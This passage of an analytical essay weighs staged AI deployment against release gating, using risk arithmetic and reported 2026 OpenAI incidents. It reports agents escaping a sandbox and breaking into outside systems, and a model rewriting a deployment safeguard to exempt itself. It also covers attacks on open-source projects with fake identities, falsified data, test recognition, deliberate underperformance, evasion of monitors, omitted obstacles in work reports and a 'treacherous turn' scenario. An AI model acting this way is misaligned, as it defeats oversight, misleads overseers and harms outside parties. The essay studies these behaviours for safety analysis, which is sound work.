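But the developer may learn too late what a model has done. UA.News' *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra release after tests*, which summarises a Live Science article, reports that on 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself with software tools) researching health spending got into an Australian government statistics portal and three more government systems. OpenAI told the authorities almost three months later. The portal held only aggregate figures, so the harm was probably small, but the ability to stop the agent did not help Australia during those three months. NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents* reports that by October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

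Publishing a model's weights is fully irreversible. In February 2023 Meta gave the weights of its first Llama model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them for anyone to download. Staged access is therefore hard to maintain once people outside the company have the weights. The release of a hosted model is reversible, but it would become irreversible if someone stole the weights. This is one reason OpenAI encrypts the stored versions of Astra.

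Suppose a model brings a benefit of 1 a year for ten years if it is harmless. There is a 20% chance that it is dangerous, in which case it does net harm of 6 a year for as long as people can use it. Three months of use will show whether it is dangerous. A developer that hosts the model can withdraw it at that point, limiting the harm to 1.5, so hosting has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 1.5), or 7.7. Publishing the weights on the first day has an expected value of (0.8 × 10) − (0.2 × 60), or −4, because published weights can't be withdrawn and the harm would last all ten years. Hosting for three months and publishing only if the model proves harmless is also worth 7.7, because by then the developer knows whether the model is dangerous.

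If the three-month trial misses half of the dangerous models, whose danger appears only after a year, hosting is still worth 7.25, but publishing after a clean trial is worth only 1.85. The permanence of publishing matters little when the evidence is complete, but here it greatly reduces the value. Hosted use also gives less complete evidence about open weights than about any other kind of release, because outsiders can retrain a downloaded model until it stops refusing harmful requests, and a hosted trial tests only the version that still refuses.

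This doesn't settle the case against open weights. Users can't lose access to a published model, and independent researchers can study it. If an equally capable model is already public, one more adds little danger. The relevant harm is what the new weights make possible beyond what people could already do.

Hosted models can also become hard to withdraw, because people come to rely on them. In August 2025 OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5, and brought it back for paying users within days after many of them complained. A firm that has built a model into its billing or hospital records would lose much more than those users did if the model were withdrawn. In Acemoglu and Lensman's terms, the chance that a sector is stuck with the technology probably rises with each year of use.

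The developer has its own commercial reasons to keep a product running. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes intense competition for business customers, with Anthropic about to list its shares and OpenAI raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion. OpenAI paused or cancelled training runs, internal work and an unreleased model in 2026, but nobody yet knows how a company would treat a dangerous model that millions of customers were using.

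### What a limited trial reveals

Small trials are good at finding common, visible failures. Before releasing Astra, OpenAI replayed 54,218 tasks that its employees had given to Codex, its coding tool, and had the new model finish them in a simulated workspace. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that its monitor flagged 34 of them (0.063%) for behaviour to which a reasonable user would strongly object, compared with 73 for the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. In one case, a safeguard allowed production deployments only from the main branch of the code, and Astra rewrote the deployment script to make an exception for itself. The exercise put nobody outside the company at risk and found faults that engineers could work on.

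Rare failures are harder to detect. None of the 54,218 tasks produced a flag at the highest severity, which OpenAI reserves for actions that form part of a broader plan against the user's interests. But if the true rate were one in 100,000 tasks, a sample of that size would contain no such cases 58% of the time, and a service that handled ten million tasks a day would have a hundred of them daily. This is the strongest argument for learning by use, since only wide use reveals failures that rare. It also supports widening use slowly, so that people watching for these failures see the first few cases.

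The count also depends on how much misbehaviour the monitor can detect. OpenAI judged behaviour mainly by reading the model's chain of thought, the notes it writes while working through a problem before it answers. The same system card reports that Astra's notes are less likely than its predecessor's to contain incriminating information. Some of the fall from 73 flags to 34 could therefore be misbehaviour that the monitor missed. OpenAI's other tests point to a real improvement, but the simulation can't distinguish better behaviour from behaviour that is harder to detect.

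The choice of test matters as much as the number of trials. OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and placed an easier target nearby that was out of bounds. GPT-5.6 Sol attacked the forbidden target in 55.4% of runs and Astra in none. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested Astra on simulated hacking challenges where earlier attempts had failed and internet access seemed to be on by accident. Astra attacked open-source projects outside its assignment in 60 of 499 runs, a problem that a developer running only OpenAI's test would have missed. In some of those runs, it invented fake identities to get malicious code accepted. When the instructions ruled out using the internet more explicitly, Astra attacked outside projects in 2 of 500 runs.

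### A system that behaves well until misbehaving would succeed

All of these trials depend on a dangerous system having some chance of revealing that it is dangerous. But a system might have aims its developers would reject, and be able to tell that they are watching and would retrain it if they found out. Its best strategy would then be to behave well for as long as misbehaving would fail. In a small trial, with few permissions and many observers, it would behave just like a safe system. Bostrom (2014) calls the later change in behavior, once misbehaving would succeed, a "treacherous turn".

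The effect on the evidence follows from Bayes' rule. Let the prior probability that the system is dangerous be 0.2, suppose that a safe system always passes the trial quietly, and let s be the chance that a dangerous one does. After a quiet trial, the probability of danger is

0.2s / (0.2s + 0.8)

Let s be the share of dangerous systems that would get through a trial without incident. If s is 0.3, because dangerous systems are usually careless, a quiet trial lowers the risk from 0.2 to 0.07. If s is 0.98, it lowers the risk only to 0.197. A developer who releases only at a risk below 0.1 would release after a quiet trial in the first case, but would learn almost nothing from it in the second. For one trial to lower the risk to 0.01, it would have to expose 96% of dangerous systems.

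Repeating the trial helps less than one might expect. The last column of the table is for the case where the 20% is split evenly between the two kinds of dangerous system.

| Quiet trials in a row | Any dangerous system is careless (s = 0.3) | Any dangerous system is strategic (s = 0.98) | It could be either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 1 | 0.070 | 0.197 | 0.138 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 0.184 | 0.102 |
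| 20 | about 0 | 0.143 | 0.077 |

Five quiet trials in the mixed case almost rule out the careless kind, so nearly all of the remaining risk is of the kind that trials can't detect. Even the slow decline in the strategic column is optimistic, because it assumes that each trial is an independent chance of a slip. If whatever kept the system quiet in the first trial also keeps it quiet in later ones, the figure stays at 0.197 however many trials the developer runs.

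This resembles Diekert's threshold without warning, but a known-safe level offers less protection here. A level of access at which one model behaved well may not be safe for its successor, which may be able to succeed at something the first model couldn't. A strategic system also violates the assumption behind Gans's table that wider use makes a warning more likely, because such a system gives no warning until wide use has given it the means to succeed.

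Small steps still have some value if the system makes mistakes, because it might misbehave too early and fail where people can see it. Developers can encourage this with traps, such as OpenAI's planted target, that make misbehaviour look as if it would work. A trap is useful only while the system can't recognise it.

Gating has the same problem. A laboratory test is itself a limited trial, so requiring a year of good test results before release is no safer than a cautious rollout if a dangerous system would pass both.

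### Models that recognise tests

Nobody has shown that any released model follows such a strategy, but researchers have found one ability it requires, the ability to recognize a test.

Apollo Research, a firm that looks for deception in AI models, tested Astra for three days before release, and OpenAI's system card includes the results. In 41.1% of samples at its second-highest reasoning effort, Astra wrote in its notes that it might be in a test, compared with 27.7% for GPT-5.5 at the same setting. At the highest effort, the figure was 50.6%. In one of Apollo's simulated tasks, Astra falsified data labels in 17 of 10,000 runs, compared with 36 of 100 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But because Astra so often suspected a test and the testing period was so short, Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about Astra's alignment in either direction. Apollo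 therefore could not say that s, as used above, was well below 1.

The rate does not always rise from one model to the next. Forkast reports that Apollo found remarks about being tested in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for an early version of GPT-5.5. These figures come from different versions and settings, and they count only what a model writes down. A lower rate could mean that a model notices tests less often, or that it mentions them less often when it does notice.

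Awareness that a setting may be simulated makes bad behaviour harder to interpret as well. In AISI's hacking simulations, Astra often considered that its surroundings might be simulated and sometimes spotted flaws in the simulation. If it attacked outsiders only when it knew they weren't real, the 60 attacks would be much weaker evidence of danger. AISI was still investigating whether this was the case. It also noted that in earlier security incidents, models from other developers had wrongly described parts of a real environment as simulated before acting out of bounds.

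A less sinister explanation for much of this is that training rewards a model for pleasing a grader, so the model learns to think about graders. Researchers at OpenAI describe a model that, when answering a survey, reasoned about which answer would earn the most reward and used words like "grade" and "score" more or less interchangeably. They call this metagaming and note that a model that behaves well because of a grader may not behave well without one. OpenAI says developers can treat a test in which a model does this much like one whose questions it saw in training. Good results can mislead even if the model has no hidden aims, and the reason s is high makes no difference to the arithmetic.

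One way to estimate s is to tell a model to misbehave secretly and see whether anyone notices. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra, when pushed to evade the company's monitors, could deliberately underperform in tests without detection and sometimes complete certain sabotage tasks unnoticed. OpenAI found no sign that Astra could hide reasoning inside innocent-looking notes, and it expects monitors that see only a model's actions to catch many highly destructive ones. The experiments measure Astra's ability to evade detection rather than its inclination to do so. Ability is the relevant quantity for a trial because s is the chance that a dangerous system gets through.

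### How OpenAI combined gates and steps

OpenAI's 2026 releases used both gating and step-by-step deployment. Its Preparedness Framework, a policy on dangerous capabilities, sets a "Critical" level in cybersecurity. A model reaches this level if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help. In August 2026 OpenAI said it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level, and on 1 September it concluded that Astra had. At that level, the framework requires stronger safeguards during development and before release.

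Astra had to pass tests of its conduct before OpenAI employees could use it as a coding agent, and its use was restricted to the company for a period before the general release on 3 September. OpenAI reports that this internal use shaped the monitoring it later built for customers, which is an example of learning from small-scale use. The advanced hacking features went first to a small group of testers, with approved defenders to get them later through a programme called Daybreak Blue. The sequence looks like Koh and Sanguanmoo's moving speed limit, except that the company that profits from the release also sets the limit and judges the evidence.

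Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported OpenAI's warning that the safeguards might slow or stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to security. OpenAI expected more disruption at launch than it wanted in the long run, and planned to loosen the controls as it learned which alarms were false.

In late September, OpenAI cancelled the October release of the next version, GPT-6.1 Astra. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) cites a *Wall Street Journal* report that the model had ignored instructions, tried to deceive researchers and gone beyond its assigned tasks in internal tests. According to Bloomberg, OpenAI gave a milder account, saying the model wasn't as good as the company wanted at "staying within scope and authorization" or at telling users what work it had done.

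The decision to hold back GPT-6.1 shows that a developer will sometimes withhold a finished and valuable product because of its own tests. But the model's faults were careless ones that testers saw, so the decision is weak evidence about whether the same tests would have stopped a model that hid its faults.

OpenAI released the replacement, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November, about seven weeks later. Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026) reports that the new model ran code of its choosing on a target in 53.5% of attempts in an internal browser-hacking test, up from 31.5% for GPT-6 Astra. No model broke into a fully protected target. OpenAI tightened the default restrictions so much that the new model is less useful than the old one even for permitted security work.

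GPT-6.2 Astra also omits known obstacles from reports on its work more often than GPT-6 Astra does. This is similar to one of the two faults for which OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The new model may still be much better than the cancelled one in this respect, but OpenAI released it with a regression from the last public version and said it was investigating the cause. A gate based on the developer's overall judgement can allow such a release, while a stated limit for each fault might have prevented it.

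### Incidents before any release

Release gates don't protect people from unreleased models, which caused much of the trouble in 2026. In July, OpenAI agents in an internal hacking test used a software flaw to escape their sandbox, a sealed environment for running risky programs, and reach the open internet. They then broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* explains that the agents were running without the usual safeguards because OpenAI had meant them to stay in the sandbox. OpenAI says retrospective tests suggest the safeguards on its public products would have prevented the attack.

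Outside testers had similar trouble. UA.News reports that in 10 of 122 runs of AISI's cybersecurity trials, agents from OpenAI and Anthropic took real actions that the researchers hadn't authorised. Some of the tasks were difficult or impossible as set, and agents that met an obstacle looked for a way around it. These runs were separate from the simulations in which Astra could not reach anything real.

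Gans's table is based on the assumption that a laboratory can find harm without exposing anybody to it. That holds for a drug in a test tube, but testing whether an agent can break into computers means running an agent that might, and an overlooked connection can let it reach computers outside the test, as if it had been deployed. For such systems, learning by waiting is partly learning by use, so holding back the release doesn't remove the risk that testing causes harm.

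OpenAI responded by moving the gate earlier, into training. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 18 August 2026) links the slowdown to the Hugging Face attack and the first evidence about Astra. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and delayed its largest planned run until 28 August, when new security requirements were in place. In September a model in training got limited internet access through another gap, and OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models.

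Training resumed on 1 October with no internet access. By then OpenAI had used its own agents to attack the training environment, and they had found weaknesses in almost every service that still had some outside connection. METR and Redwood Research, two groups that evaluate AI risks, found several more. These findings showed that the earlier quiet months were little evidence that the environment was secure.

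According to Engadget's *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training*, the restriction will last until better safeguards "justify broader internet access", but OpenAI hasn't said what those safeguards would look like. Because the standard is unstated, outsiders can't tell whether the company has met or changed it.

### The dispute over learning from release

In its documents, OpenAI gives several reasons for continuing to release models in stages. Use reveals things that tests don't, as when internal use of Astra shaped the monitoring for customers. Safeguards have improved with each launch since February 2026, when OpenAI first treated a model as highly capable in cybersecurity. In a set of attempts to trick models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of the requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Release also helps defenders, who need capable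 models to find flaws before attackers do. Finally, OpenAI says it is willing to slow down when its protections are insufficient, and the cancelled model is the best evidence of this.

This argument applies well to misuse. People who want to trick a model keep trying new methods, each attempt leaves a record, and the company can block the method afterwards. Attackers sometimes hold a method back, but there are many of them and they don't coordinate, so a serious weakness is fairly unlikely to stay hidden through months of wide use.

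The AI blogger thezvi makes the critics' case in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, his review of OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026). He credits the company with reporting bad results plainly. He mainly argues that a model that only matches its predecessor's scores has lost ground, because tests become more misleading as models get better at recognising them, and the tasks become more demanding. GPT-6.2 Astra performed about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most conduct tests, but it showed more signs of recognising tests and, in some of them, was better at evading the monitoring of its notes. He thinks OpenAI's precautions have some value but doubts they would be enough when it mattered most, and he sees no plan to restore the monitoring.

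He also suspects that the model deliberately did badly on tests of biological knowledge, because OpenAI's own high-level tests showed a slight decline while an outside group, Sequitur Research, found large improvements. He may be right, but the same pattern would appear if the two sets of tests measured different skills, and two experts who judged the model's ideas about threats also found them weak.

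OpenAI partly agrees with its critics. It writes that if monitoring keeps getting weaker at this rate, it will probably soon have much less confidence that it can detect many kinds of misbehaviour. It released Astra anyway because it regards a model's underlying alignment as the main protection and monitoring as a second layer, and its tests showed that Astra was better aligned than the previous model. Critics reply that a model's awareness of being tested undermines those tests. Whether release in steps is a sound policy for this danger depends on the value of s for systems of this kind, which neither side has measured.

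Evidence that doesn't rely on a model's behavior could change this assessment. OpenAI is exploring monitors that read a model's internal activity instead of its notes. If such a monitor reliably caught models that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave, it would lower s for both laboratory tests and live use.

### Four kinds of deployment

The condition on how harm grows has the least evidence. Perrier (2025), in *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk*, works out how sudden jumps past a critical point could produce rare, extreme losses, but has no data on real systems. Most harm from a hosted assistant probably comes in many small pieces, such as bad advice or a scam letter, so it should rise with use. By contrast, an agent connected to a power grid can do limited damage with permission to read data, but one further permission may be enough for it to cause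 a blackout.

Using a model internally for AI research can have delayed effects. GPT-6.2 Astra is the first publicly released OpenAI model to meet the company's "High" level for AI self-improvement, meaning the ability to help build better AI. In passages that thezvi quotes, OpenAI considers how such a model might corrupt the research it works on by altering test results, producing unsuitable training data or misleading researchers about an experiment. The corrupted work could look ordinary and do no immediate harm, yet compromise the safety measures for later models. If OpenAI discovered this and immediately switched the model off, it would still have to work out which of its data, code and newer models to trust.

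A developer can watch internal use more closely than any other kind. OpenAI monitors every Astra task that uses tools, and before it widened internal use of GPT-6.2 Astra, it built a central system, Control Room, that can stop the models' work. Once a developer releases a model's weights publicly, it cannot monitor how the model is used, so it may take a long time to learn of even frequent harm.

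The entries below are judgements, and a particular model or customer could change any of them.

| Deployment | Can the developer undo it? | What does limited use reveal? | How does harm grow? | When does harm show? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hosted assistant | Mostly, though less as customers come to depend on it; past misuse is permanent | Common failures and many tricks for misuse; few rare failures | Mostly with the amount of use | Days to months; years for effects on habits and skills |
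| Open-weight release | No | How the original behaves, but not what people can make of a retrained copy | With the number of capable bad actors; may jump if the model removes a barrier to building a weapon | Late, and perhaps never traceable to the model |
| Agent with access to critical systems | Access yes, damage often not; harder once staff can no longer do the work themselves | Careless errors, but not misconduct that waits for more access | May jump with a single extra permission | At once for an outage; late for a hidden way in |
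| Internal use in AI research | The model yes, its influence on later models only in part | Careless errors under close monitoring, but not subtle sabotage | Unknown; may build up from one model to the next | Possibly not until a later model is in use |
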